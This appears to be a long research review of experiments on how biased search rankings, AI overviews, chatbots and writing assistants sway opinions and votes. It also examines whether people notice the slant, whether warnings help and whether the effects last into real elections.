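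In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user. Neither instruction changed the results. But the persuasive version was a weak test of whether slanted answers change beliefs, because the model argued for a randomly chosen side and the main measure was how well people told true statements from false ones. If the model persuaded half its users toward a true statement and half away from it, the two effects would cancel out.

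The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* says that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is reasonable for the knowledge people gain from mainstream models. The paper notes that it left out models with a reputation for strong political bias, and that its chatbots mostly lacked the web search that newer ones have.

### How the question shapes the answer

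In all of these experiments, the model's lean only partly determines the answer, because the person chooses the question. To see how much the wording matters, Kateryna Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam collected Google results for a week in January 2026, which they describe in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*. The searches covered "chemtrails", the old theory that aircraft trails are a secret programme to alter the weather, and 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents.

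For each subject, Kasianenko and colleagues compared neutral queries with ones that a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation" instead of "15-minute cities". The believers' wording produced notably different AI Overviews. Most still rejected the conspiracy theory, but often did little more than call it "misinformation". On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. In one, Google's model described control as the point "where critics focus their backlash, blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The overviews on chemtrails rarely mentioned the theory. Google had demoted problematic chemtrail results after criticism in 2015, and the researchers conclude that it could do the same for newer theories.

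Google said that its overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". Searchers want some matching, since an answer about segregation should mention segregation. Matching becomes a problem when the answer adopts a false assumption in the question.

The answer can also depend on who is asking. *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* analysed what GPT-3 wrote to people who disagreed about climate change. GPT-3 cited outside links more often to people whose opinion was in the minority. It also gave more justification and scientific evidence to people whose level of education put them in the study's minority group. Two people who ask a chatbot about the same subject may therefore read different material, even if neither wants a slanted answer.

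When users' wording influences the answers they get, it is harder to tell whether the answers influence what users believe. People who suspect that 15-minute cities are a plot might type suspicious queries, read sympathetic overviews and remain suspicious. Their beliefs would match the answers even if the answers had no effect. But the overviews could also have kept them from learning that they were wrong, if a neutral query would have produced an answer that corrected them. Kasianenko and colleagues studied only the text of the overviews. To measure its effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people with the same views to read the overview for one wording or the other.

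Most people may not slant their questions much. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, about 81% of opening messages simply asked what the policy was, and only around 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, compared with 48% in the budget task. The models that Potter and colleagues tested favoured Biden whichever candidate the participant preferred, so they were not simply mirroring the user.

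Developers also shape the answer before anyone types a question. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. On survey questions about policy, the raw versions mostly gave answers near the political centre, while the trained versions came close to the average strong Democrat. So a lean that no user requested may still result from a company's decisions, whether or not the company foresaw it. A company can also add a slant later through hidden instructions, and to the user it would look the same as a default slant.

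### Which text counts as neutral?

The size of a default slant depends on the baseline. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia, which many people would otherwise read, but its volunteer editors also decide what to include. Using the midpoint between the deliberately liberal and conservative summaries instead, about 3.52 on the opinion scale, would reduce the default slant from 0.10 to roughly 0.05 and make Wikipedia slightly conservative. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the Wikipedia text also shifted opinions.

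*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) also uses partisan versions as reference points, but to measure slant in the text itself. Four models each summarised 20,344 news articles on five issues, including abortion and gun control. For each article, they produced a default summary, one aligned with Democrats and one aligned with Republicans. The default summaries leaned liberal, though how far varied by model and issue. This method doesn't require anyone to write a neutral summary, but the result depends on how partisan each model makes the two aligned versions. A mild Republican version and a strongly partisan Democratic one would shift the midpoint between them.

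A third option is to have the chatbot answer only from an official text. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini that answered questions about California's 2024 ballot measures using only the state's voter guide. The guide contains an impartial analysis and arguments from both sides. Of 1,463 participants, half used the chatbot and half read the guide. The chatbot improved accuracy on in-depth questions by 18% and had no clear effect on how people said they voted, though the estimates were imprecise. Limiting a model to a text that both sides helped write gives it less choice over what to include, but someone has to produce such a text for every question.

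Comparing models with people does not give a more stable answer. Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to vote on bills as members of Congress and to answer policy questions as voters. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the first test and among the most liberal on the second. Every model fell on the Democratic side when compared with voters, but most looked moderate on the main left–right dimension when compared with members of Congress.

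The team also gave newer models the users' questions from 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT. Three other models then classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. The table covers the 883 questions for which all three gave valid classifications.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
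| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Most answers were neutral by this standard, which may help explain why models given no instruction to take a side didn't shift opinion in the experiment. But the judges were also language models, and may have the same political lean they were used to detect. Their agreement was only modest (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average lean also doesn't show how often a model takes a side. Grok gave liberal answers only 7 percentage points more often than conservative ones, nearly the same gap as in the original ChatGPT answers, but it took a side about a third of the time, compared with a fifth for ChatGPT.

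Hewitt and colleagues use the results of deliberative polls as their standard, so they don't have to define a neutral text. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. The researchers chose 65 proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023, and compared how opinion moved in the polls with how it moved after a conversation with a model. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations (p = 0.02 for American politics and p = 0.01 for rules about chatbots). By this standard, some of what looks like a default slant could be what people conclude once they know more.

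The travel group showed no such pattern, but it was only a third as large as the group that discussed policy, so a weak pattern would have been harder to detect. Deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while talking with a model left it unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more than a group of strangers would, though they did not test this. The polls also involve selection, because experts decide what goes into the briefing material.

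## Do people notice the slant, and does a warning protect them?

Most participants in Epstein and Robertson's 2015 paper showed no awareness that the rankings were biased, and the few who did moved even further toward the favoured candidate. These results cast doubt on the idea that people can protect themselves by noticing a slant and then discounting the answer or looking for the other side. Researchers have since tried warnings on search results, chatbots and writing assistants, with mixed success.

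### "Did anything bother you?"

After the search, Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, and those who said yes could explain in a text box. The researchers counted people as aware of the bias only if their comment contained a term such as "biased", "slanted" or "skewed". They avoided asking about bias directly because a leading question can prompt people to report bias they had not noticed.

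By this measure, the share of people in the slanted groups who showed no awareness rose from 75% to 85% to 100% across the three San Diego experiments, as the researchers disguised the bias more heavily. It was 91.4% in the US online experiment and 99.5% in India. Epstein's group asked much the same question in later experiments, and the table instead shows the share of people who counted as aware.

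| Experiment | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| San Diego 1, no disguise | 25% |
| San Diego 2, one opposing page in fourth place | 15% |
| San Diego 3, one opposing page in third place | 0% |
| US online, one opposing page in third place | 8.6% |
| India | 0.5% |
| British election, no disguise | 8.1% |
| Answer-box study, biased results without a box | 19.7% |
| Answer-box study, biased results with a box | 27.2% |
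| Artificial intelligence, no disguise | 38.2% |
| Fracking, no disguise | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation, no disguise | 28.6% |

The share of people who notice a biased ranking varies widely. When the bias was undisguised, it ranged from 8.1% for the British election to 50.3% for fracking. When researchers disguised the bias, none of 68 people in San Diego noticed it, but 120 of 1,400 did in the US online experiment, which used the same disguise. Epstein and colleagues write in their 2022 answer-box paper that awareness drops to zero when the bias is disguised, which fits the San Diego result but not the US one.

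The British experiments also give a strong reason to doubt the measure of awareness itself. Only 21.5% of participants who saw a banner stating that their results favoured a named candidate counted as aware. Ignoring the banner can explain at most part of this, because the banner also affected people who counted as unaware. Their VMP, the relative increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, was 36.8% without a banner and 23.6% with one, so many of those shown the warning must have read it and responded to it.

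The question therefore measures how many people complained about bias, not how many noticed it. A participant who wrote "every page praised Cameron" would not have used any of the listed terms. Others might have noticed the bias and not minded. Indian voters may have expected partisan coverage during a campaign, which would make the 99.5% figure especially uninformative. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives only a lower bound on awareness.

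False alarms seem rarer than missed cases. In the answer-box study, none of the 58 people who saw balanced results and no box reported bias. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking the indirect question first and then a direct one, and by asking a control group both questions. The control group's answers would show how many people report bias when there is none.

### Who notices

People seem to notice a slant more readily when it goes against their own view. In the 2023 writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about 10% of people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30% when it didn't.

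The answer-box study shows a similar pattern. Based on the counts implied by its published percentages, about 16% of people who already preferred the favoured candidate noticed the bias when there was no box, compared with 24% of those who preferred the opponent. With a box, the figures were 22% and 33%. In the 2015 US experiment, however, the two rates were almost identical.

If this pattern is real, people whose views match the slant most need a second opinion but are less likely than others to seek one. They have little reason to question the answer, and may become more confident without hearing the other side.

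Participants in the 2026 writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues also seldom objected. About three-quarters of those who received slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. But "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments, so some participants could have agreed because the suggestions seemed reasonable, even if they noticed that all of them took one side.

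Draws and colleagues asked participants how diverse the search results seemed, and found no difference in their ratings between the more and less biased orders. The participants were right in one sense, because only the order of the results differed. A question about the diversity of the whole page could easily miss a bias in the order.

### Does noticing the bias strengthen its effect?

In the 2015 US experiment, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who showed awareness of the bias and 36.3% among the 1,280 who did not. Epstein and Robertson suggested that people trust search engines so much that they take the bias they notice as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better.

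The difference is too small to support this. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 32.4% to 57.6% for aware people and 32.6% to 40.1% for the others. The percentages imply that the favoured candidate's supporters in the aware group rose from 60 to 87. If they had risen to 82 instead, the two groups would have been about equal. In India, the VMP of 33.3% among ten aware people is a net gain of only one or two votes.

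Some later experiments found much larger differences, but VMP can exaggerate them. If few of the people who notice the bias initially support the favoured candidate, even a small gain produces a high VMP. The last column of the table instead divides the gain by the number who started on the other side, since only they could move toward the favoured candidate. These figures use counts worked out from the published percentages.

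| Experiment | Aware people | VMP, aware / unaware | Gain as a share of those who began on the other side, aware / unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| US online, 2015 | 120 | 45.0% / 36.3% | 45% / 36% |
| British election, no warning | 65 | 67.9% / 36.8% | 51% / 36% |
| Biased results, no box | 41 | 68.8% / 39.5% | 44% / 42% |
| Biased results and a biased box | 58 | 76.9% / 40.7% | 63% / 58% |
| Balanced results and a biased box | 23 | 12.5% / 44.4% | 7% / 27% |

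With this adjustment, most of the difference disappears in the two answer-box groups with biased results, while some remains in the 2015 and British experiments. Among people who saw a biased box above balanced results, the difference is reversed, though the 12.5% appears to be a rise from eight supporters to nine.

Even a reliable difference would not show that awareness caused the larger shift, because the researchers did not assign awareness at random. Someone who opens more pages has more chances both to notice that the pages favour one candidate and to be persuaded by them. In the British experiment, people who showed awareness did click more on lower-ranked results. To test the effect of awareness, researchers have to create it in a random half of participants, for example by showing them a warning.

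### Alerts on search results

Epstein and colleagues tested warnings in their British election experiments on 3,600 people from 39 countries, about 86% of whom were in the United States. They randomly assigned people to three groups of 1,200. The first group saw no warning. The second saw a banner with a caution symbol, which named the candidate their ranking favoured. The third saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured. In each group, 400 people saw a ranking that favoured David Cameron, 400 saw one that favoured Ed Miliband, and 400 saw results that alternated between the two.

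The table covers the 800 people in each set who saw a slanted ranking.

| Warning | VMP | Gain in percentage points | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 19.1 | 182 | 29 |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11.0 | 120 | 32 |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5 | 102 | 50 |

The banner removed about 43% of the effect, and the banner with labels removed about 65%. On the 11-point voting scale, the Cameron and Miliband groups moved apart by 2.8 points without a warning, 1.8 with the banner, and 1.1 with the banner and labels. Participants were randomly assigned, so the warnings clearly caused these large reductions. The reductions are also the best evidence against the idea that awareness strengthens the effect of a biased ranking, at least when awareness comes from an explicit warning.

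The two warnings may have worked differently. The first 15 results favoured one candidate and the last 15 favoured the other. People who could see this from the labels clicked more on the 16th result and spent more time on it, so the labels helped them find pages favouring the other candidate. The banner alone did not detectably change which pages people opened. People who saw it may have read the same pages but given them less weight. The banner may also have revealed what the experiment was about, leading people to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect).

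Epstein and colleagues report that only alternating the results eliminated the effect completely. That is almost true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate for people to move toward. Many people still changed their minds, and of the 400 who saw alternating results without a warning, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. Alternating results is a sensible way to avoid favouring one of two candidates, but someone has to decide which sides to include.

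Accurate alerts need a similar judgment. Epstein and colleagues knew which candidate each page favoured because four people had rated the pages beforehand. An alert system covering searches on any subject would need software to rate the pages, and a wrong label could also steer people.

### Labels for people with strong views

*Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (Wu, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested stance labels that a language model had assigned to search results. The 203 participants held strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. Some saw results without labels, some saw each result labelled "against", "neutral" or "in favor", and others saw the labels with the words behind the model's decision highlighted. The top four results all opposed the participant's view for half of the sample and were neutral for the other half.

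The preregistered measure was the diversity of the results people clicked:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's clicks that went to each of the three stances. H is 0 when every click goes to one stance and about 1.1 when the clicks are evenly split. Labels raised H significantly (p < 0.001). On pages with neutral results at the top, H rose from 0.24 to 0.55 with labels and to 0.63 with labels and highlighting. On biased pages, the increase was smaller, from about 0.52 to 0.64 at most, though the difference between the increases could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

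A higher score on this diversity measure is not necessarily better. Wu and colleagues defined a neutral page as one with no arguments or with equally many on both sides. Someone who opened one partisan page from each side would score 0.69, compared with 0 for someone who opened four balanced pages. People with plain results clicked on more neutral pages, so part of the labels' effect was to draw readers from neutral pages toward partisan ones.

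The labels had no detectable effect on how far attitudes moved (p = 0.74). Participants moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, whichever display they saw. This measure ignored direction, so it could not show whether labels reduced movement toward the top-ranked side. The researchers had also told all participants that the results might be biased, so the experiment tested what labels add to a general warning.

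Wu and colleagues showed participants only results that the model had classified correctly. Labels in real use would be less reliable, because the model scored 0.72 across all its test results on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

### Warnings about writing assistants and chatbots

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some of the 1,097 participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in attitudes toward the assistant's position. The researchers had expected warnings to work because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation.

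Published accounts differ on what the warning said. Scientific American describes a warning about possible misinformation, but also quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that they told people the AI was biased and "nothing helped". Science News compares the warning to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The wording matters because a warning about mistakes would do little to protect people against suggestions that are true but slanted.

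The experiment may also have been too small to detect partial protection. If the researchers split participants evenly between a control group and three groups that used the assistant (unwarned, warned and debriefed), each group had about 274 people. That is probably enough to detect the effect of a warning that removed the whole shift, but not one that removed a quarter of it.

A larger experiment with a chatbot did find partial protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

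Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI models have biases that their developers try to correct, but was not told which way those biases lean. A third group read that the model's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. A fourth group received the same message with more detail, including a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

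Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter party warning and 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Both reduced it significantly more than the notice that gave no direction. People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

The true reductions may be somewhat larger than 23% and 28%. The researchers chose people who agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. The warnings could not have prevented that part of the change.

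Telling people only that a text comes from AI may not change how much they agree with it. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate statements about men and women, half of them biased and based on Google's autocomplete suggestions. Average agreement was 3.6 out of 5 whether or not participants had read that some of the statements were AI-generated. But participants weren't told which statements were AI-generated or that those statements were slanted.

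### Why some warnings work better than others

The best-supported explanation is that, to work, a warning has to specify which way the material leans. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that directional warnings worked better than general ones in the same experiment. The banner Epstein and colleagues used also named the favoured candidate, and they cite an earlier study of vaccination searches in which general warnings about misleading information had little effect unless they came with clear facts. A person who knows only that an assistant may be biased can't tell whether to adjust their opinion up or down.

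Another possibility is that warnings work better when people can easily reach the other side. A search page contains opposing results, and labels show where they are. A writing assistant offers one sentence at a time, so a warned writer would have to think of the missing arguments alone. This is conjecture, as no experiment has given writers both a warning and opposing suggestions. It also can't fully explain the search findings, since the banner worked without detectably changing what people read.

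The timing of a warning might also matter. The search alerts stayed beside the results, whereas the writing warnings came before or after the task. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need a warning alongside each suggestion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings came before the conversation and still had some effect, so a warning given in advance can help, though one shown at the moment of influence might help more.

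The reactive writing that Bhat and colleagues describe could also make warnings less effective. A warned writer could check each suggestion, find nothing wrong and still end up with a one-sided essay. Whether this happens is unknown.

An experiment could separate the first and third explanations by giving writers the same slanted assistant and varying the warning. Some writers would get a general warning and others would be told which way the assistant leans, and the warning would appear either once at the start or beside every suggestion. Adding a button that requests an argument for the other side would test the second explanation.

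### Not noticing is not the same as being deceived

Deceiving someone means leading them to believe something false. Someone who reads a summary about zoos that mentions only breeding programmes may not notice that it leaves out cages. If the statements are true, the summary may not have given them any false belief about zoos. But if they think it covered both sides, they have a false belief about the summary. The same sentences could appear under the heading "the case for zoos" without misleading anyone in this way.

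Noticing a slant does not always prevent deception either. In the voice-assistant experiment, swapping the names made some answers false, so a listener could realise that every answer favoured one candidate and still believe a false claim about the other. A listener who recognised the slant would have a reason to look for arguments on the other side, but would need to check the facts to find the error.

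A warning can also make people less likely to give up a false belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison told both Democrats and Republicans that the same model leaned against their party, although the model was meant to give them accurate information. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it after the conversation, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer warning.

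## Do the effects last and carry over to real elections and daily use?

In most of the experiments so far, people spent a few minutes with slanted material and gave their opinions in the same session. An election campaign lasts for months, and people use search engines and chatbots for years. To predict the effect of slanted answers over that time, researchers have to estimate how many people would see them, how often, and how much of the change in opinion would remain when people voted. Epstein and Robertson made such a prediction in 2015 using a short formula.

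### The winning margin a ranking could overturn

For a race between two candidates, the formula is:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin, as a share of all votes, that a biased ranking could overturn. The share of voters with internet access is i, and the share of those voters who are undecided is u.

Epstein and Robertson's example sets i at 80%, u at 10% and VMP at 25%. In an electorate of 100,000, that means 80,000 people are online and 8,000 of them are undecided. If the undecided voters are evenly split, 4,000 lean towards each candidate. The ranking raises the favoured candidate's support among them by 25%, from 4,000 to 5,000, and leaves the opponent with 3,000. The resulting lead of 2,000 votes is 2% of the electorate, which matches 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25.

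Only 1,000 people changed their minds, but each switch changes the margin by two votes. In general, i × u ÷ 2 of the electorate initially leans towards the favoured candidate. Multiplying by VMP gives the share who switch, and doubling that gives the change in the margin, i × u × VMP.

Zweig rejects both the formula and VMP because each combines two opposite manipulations. But the formula still works when the candidates start level, because it gives the average of the margins the two manipulations would produce.

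The result depends heavily on which experiment supplies the VMP. The table keeps i at 80% and u at 10%.

| Source of the VMP | VMP | W |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson's example | 25% | 2.0% |
| US online experiment, Australian candidates | 37.1% | 3.0% |
| Trump–Clinton experiment, one search | 11.5% and 14.3% | 0.9% and 1.1% |
| India, 2014 | 10.6% | 0.8% |

Even the Indian figure is too high, because the formula assumes the favoured candidate starts with half the undecided voters, but India had three candidates. Calculated directly from the published counts, the favoured candidate's average gain on the strongest rival was about 6 percentage points. If 8% of the electorate is both online and undecided, this would change the overall margin by about 0.5 percentage points.

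Zweig describes the Indian result as a shift of 2% to 4% "of all voters". That figure covers all the voters in the experiment, but Epstein and Robertson recruited only people who called themselves undecided. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided, the shift across the electorate would be a tenth as large.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula also assumes that every undecided voter with internet access searches for the candidates and sees results that consistently favour the same one. It further assumes that nothing they see elsewhere counteracts the ranking and that none of the effect fades before they vote. These assumptions all raise the estimate.

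Two more factors would make them explicit:

W = i × u × e × r × VMP

Here e is the share of undecided voters online who see the biased results, and r is the share of the effect that remains on election day. Suppose half of them see the results and 40% of the effect remains. The 2% margin in Epstein and Robertson's example then falls to 0.4%, and a VMP of 13%, typical of the Trump–Clinton experiment, gives a margin of 0.2%. These values of e and r are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either for a biased search engine.

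Even a small shift in votes can decide a close election. Epstein and Robertson note that the 2010 Australian election was won by 0.24%, and that nearly a quarter of national elections worldwide have margins below 3%. They also argue that a real search company could have more influence than their experiments did, because it could keep improving its rankings, show them only to susceptible voters and repeat them for months. Their conclusion that a VMP of at least 20% "should be relatively easy to achieve" relies on these possibilities and on the Indian calculation, which left out people who shifted away from the candidate the rankings favored.

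### Three searches in one sitting

Epstein and colleagues tested repeated exposure in all three experiments in their 2025 paper. In the Trump–Clinton experiment, some participants searched Kadoodle three times in a row. Each search returned 30 results ranked to favour the same candidate, with 20 new pages in the second search and ten in the third. The other two experiments used the 2019 Australian election, which the American participants knew almost nothing about. In one, participants saw three batches of 14 posts on an imitation of Twitter, each batch with two negative news alerts about the same candidate. In the other, they asked the imitation voice assistant Dyslexa two questions in each of three rounds.

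The published VMPs and test statistics imply the shares of people choosing the favoured candidate in this table.

| Experiment | Before | After one exposure | After two | After three | VMP after one, two and three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, Trump or Clinton (176 people) | 48% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% |
| Twitter imitation, Australian candidates (322) | 51% | 77% | 83% | 87% | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% |
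| Voice assistant, Australian candidates (318) | 46% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% |

Repetition increased the effect in all three experiments, but by less each time. In the search experiment, the favoured candidates gained a net 12 supporters after the first search, five after the second and two after the third. The third search had fewer new pages, which may explain part of the decline.

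The search experiment also included 176 people who saw a biased ranking only once. Their VMP was 11.5%, which Epstein and colleagues report was significantly lower than the 22.6% after three searches (p = 0.006). But their test wrongly treats VMP as a simple share of the 176 people in each set. The favoured candidates gained a net 19 supporters after three searches and 11 after one. When the test accounts for people who moved in both directions, a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.2).

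The 11-point voting scale shows even less sign that three searches did more than one. People who searched once moved 0.62 points towards the favoured candidate, and those who searched three times moved 0.60. Within the three-search group, however, the average move grew from 0.40 points after the first search to 0.58 after the second. So there is reasonable evidence that a second biased search adds something, but weak evidence that three searches have twice the effect of one.

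The three searches took about 19 minutes in total. The experiment therefore shows that effects can build up somewhat within a session, but it didn't test what happens when searches are weeks apart and people hear other things in between. Participants also answered the same voting question four times, which gave them more chances to guess what the researchers expected.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that dozens or hundreds of exposures before an election could have a larger effect than their experiments measured. The best test of this idea over a longer period is a study by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot covertly argued about basic income over eight weeks and had little effect on people's views. This suggests that small influences don't necessarily add up. But the study covered only one policy, and the chatbot made its arguments only when they fit the conversation, so the result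 doesn't rule out a cumulative effect from search rankings.

### How soon the researchers asked

Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that they "cannot rule out" a temporary effect, and that attitude changes produced in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. Ten years later, Epstein and colleagues write that their findings do not show how long the effects last. Most of the other main experiments have the same limitation.

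| Experiments | When people reported the outcome |
|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson's searches | Straight after a search of at most 15 minutes |
| Draws and colleagues' balanced lists | Straight after an average of 3.3 minutes with the results |
| Xu and colleagues' health summaries | Straight after viewing the page |
| Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant | Later in the same session |
| Potter and colleagues' political conversations | Straight after five exchanges |

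The several-week gap in the second writing experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues came before people used the assistant, so it does not show how long their new opinions lasted. Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment did not measure opinions.

Better evidence on durability comes from conversations in which researchers told a model to persuade people. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The effects faded more in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested British political issues. After a month, 36% to 42% of the original effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

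These results show that a single conversation can have a lasting effect, but they may not apply to a biased ranking or a one-sided summary. Costello and colleagues' model responded to each person's reasons for believing the theory, often with facts the person had never heard. Someone who chose Gillard after skimming a few pages about her might forget the reasons within days. Researchers could test this by inviting the participants in a search experiment back a month later and asking the same question without showing them anything new.

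Fading would also matter less if the bias came late in the campaign, because the effect of a ranking seen on the last weekend would need to last only a few days. Many undecided voters search for candidates around then, so an average over the whole campaign could understate the effect.

### Undecided people who were paid to search

Researchers chose people without firm opinions to find out whether rankings could influence them at all. That is a sensible first test, but the result applies only to similar people. In the two 2025 experiments with Australian candidates, Epstein and colleagues excluded people who knew a lot about Australian politics, so the VMPs of 50% to 99% describe people choosing between candidates they knew little about.

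Voters in a real election may be undecided for other reasons, such as disliking both candidates or having little interest in politics. Those with little interest may neither search nor vote. An experiment that pays people to search can't show how many would have searched unprompted. In the San Diego experiments, 52% of participants said they had ever used a search engine to learn about candidates, compared with 86% of the Mechanical Turk workers in the US online experiment. Those workers also reported searching about twice as often each day, so an estimate of e based on them would probably be too high for the general population.

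Online samples can also differ politically from the electorate. In the Trump–Clinton search experiment, 38% of participants called themselves liberal and 15% conservative. Weighting can correct for some of these differences. In India, weighting by age, sex and location lowered the VMP only slightly, from 10.6% to about 9.5%. But if other Indian voters would answer differently from English-speaking internet users because their experience of politics is different, weighting can't correct for that.

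The search was also unusual because Epstein and colleagues had already typed a neutral query into Kadoodle, so participants didn't choose their own words. They suggest that the neutral wording may have inflated the effect by making people trust the results more. Real searchers would also see the names of familiar websites, talk to friends and watch the news between searches. These influences could weaken a biased ranking's effect, or strengthen it if they favoured the same candidate.

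### What field studies of elections found

Effects on real votes are usually much smaller than the percentages from search experiments. Epstein and Robertson compare their results with a 2007 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, which measured how the gradual spread of Fox News, a conservative television channel, across American towns affected voting. Where the channel was available, Republicans gained between 0.4% and 0.7% of the vote in the 2000 presidential election. The estimated effect in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, was 10,757 votes.

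Epstein and Robertson call the Fox News effect small compared with SEME. But the Fox News figure covers everyone in a town, including people who never watched the channel, while VMP covers only people who saw a biased ranking and measures a relative increase. In the Trump–Clinton experiment, about 6% to 7% of the people who saw one biased search moved, on balance, to the favoured candidate. If 8% of the electorate were online, undecided and exposed to such a ranking, about 0.5% of all votes would move to that candidate. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for India.

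A biased search engine would therefore have roughly the same effect as Fox News, even if every undecided voter online saw its rankings just before voting. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted viewers. The findings from search experiments during live elections are also compatible with that range. But the Fox News estimate comes from actual votes after long exposure, while the search estimate comes from a questionnaire.

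Studies of ballot order isolate something closer to ranking, since they compare the votes a candidate receives when listed first and when listed lower. Epstein and Robertson cite an experiment in which being listed first produced a 15% gain in votes. In real elections, the effect has varied by type of race. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) studied California elections from 1978 to 2002, using the state's lottery system for changing the order of names between districts. In general elections, being listed first helped minor-party candidates and candidates in nonpartisan races, but had no detectable effect for the major parties. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, any candidate gained from being listed first.

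This fits the search experiments, in which order had the most influence on choices between unfamiliar candidates. A biased ranking may therefore be a greater threat in a primary, a local election or a referendum on a little-known question than in a presidential race. The comparison is imperfect because a high-ranked page contains arguments that a ballot doesn't.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments on contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail with nine of their own. The average effect on candidate choice in general elections was about zero. Campaigns did persuade some people when they contacted them long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it faded before the vote. Effects measured minutes after a search may fade in the same way.

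The estimate of zero is an average, and other studies have found that campaign advertising changes vote choice by a point or two. Campaigns also face opponents who respond, and voters know that a leaflet is trying to persuade them. People are more likely to trust a search engine, so it might have a larger effect. Still, the field experiments are a good reason to doubt that a shift of 20 or 30 points on a questionnaire would last through a contested campaign.

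### Epstein's case against Google

Epstein argues that a search engine could have more power over elections than a television channel because it has little competition. In most countries, one company handles nearly all searches. Candidates can't answer a ranking the way they can answer a hostile advertisement. Few voters would notice the bias, and the company could show biased results only to people it had identified as undecided, so a regulator's own searches would look normal. He and Robertson add that the bias could arise without any employee intending it. If popular pages rank higher and high-ranked pages make a candidate more popular, an ordinary algorithm could amplify an early lead.

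Google's replies have mostly concerned what it does and intends. Addady (2015) reports in *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'* that the company first said changing its approach to providing relevant answers would undermine people's trust. Amit Singhal, then its head of search, denied that Google could secretly influence elections and wrote that it had never re-ranked results on any topic "to manipulate user sentiment".

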